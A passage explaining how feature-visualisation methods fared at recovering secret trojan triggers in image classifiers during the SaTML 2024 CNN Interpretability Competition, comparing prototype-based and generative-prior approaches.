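A visualisation can also leave out the behaviour an investigator is looking for. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find trojans, which are planted flaws that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. In the contest's network, for example, a fork in a photograph could cause the answer "cicada". The organisers kept four of the 16 triggers secret and invited entrants to guess them.

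Tagade and Rumbelow entered a version of their prototypes. They found that maximising the class logit tended to bring out the strong natural features of the class and obscure subtle features such as triggers. They therefore replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity and encouraged the images for each class to differ. They correctly guessed three of the four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot and a chair) but mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. The potted plant was the most effective trigger, causing the intended error 40% of the time, so they didn't miss it because it was weak. Natural features still tended to dominate the images, and they thought reliable detection would probably need larger batches and careful tuning.

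This finding concerns the logit objective, but a requirement to resemble real images could cause the same problem. The potted plant made the network output "punching bag". Ordinary photographs of punching bags seldom contain potted plants, so a method that matches their activations would tend to leave the plant out. The resulting image could pass every test against those photographs and show no sign of the trojan. Casper and colleagues suggest that prototypes may be good at showing uncommon features because the method assumes so little about what an image should look like.

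However, a generative prior does not always hide triggers. One team fine-tuned an image generator to produce patches that caused the planted errors. They identified all four secret triggers and set a new record for helping people recognise the other 12. Another team refined their images with a diffusion model and identified three of the secret triggers. Their images were the most realistic in the contest. Both teams also penalised images that resembled the target class, which steered the search away from the natural features that had obscured triggers in the prototypes.
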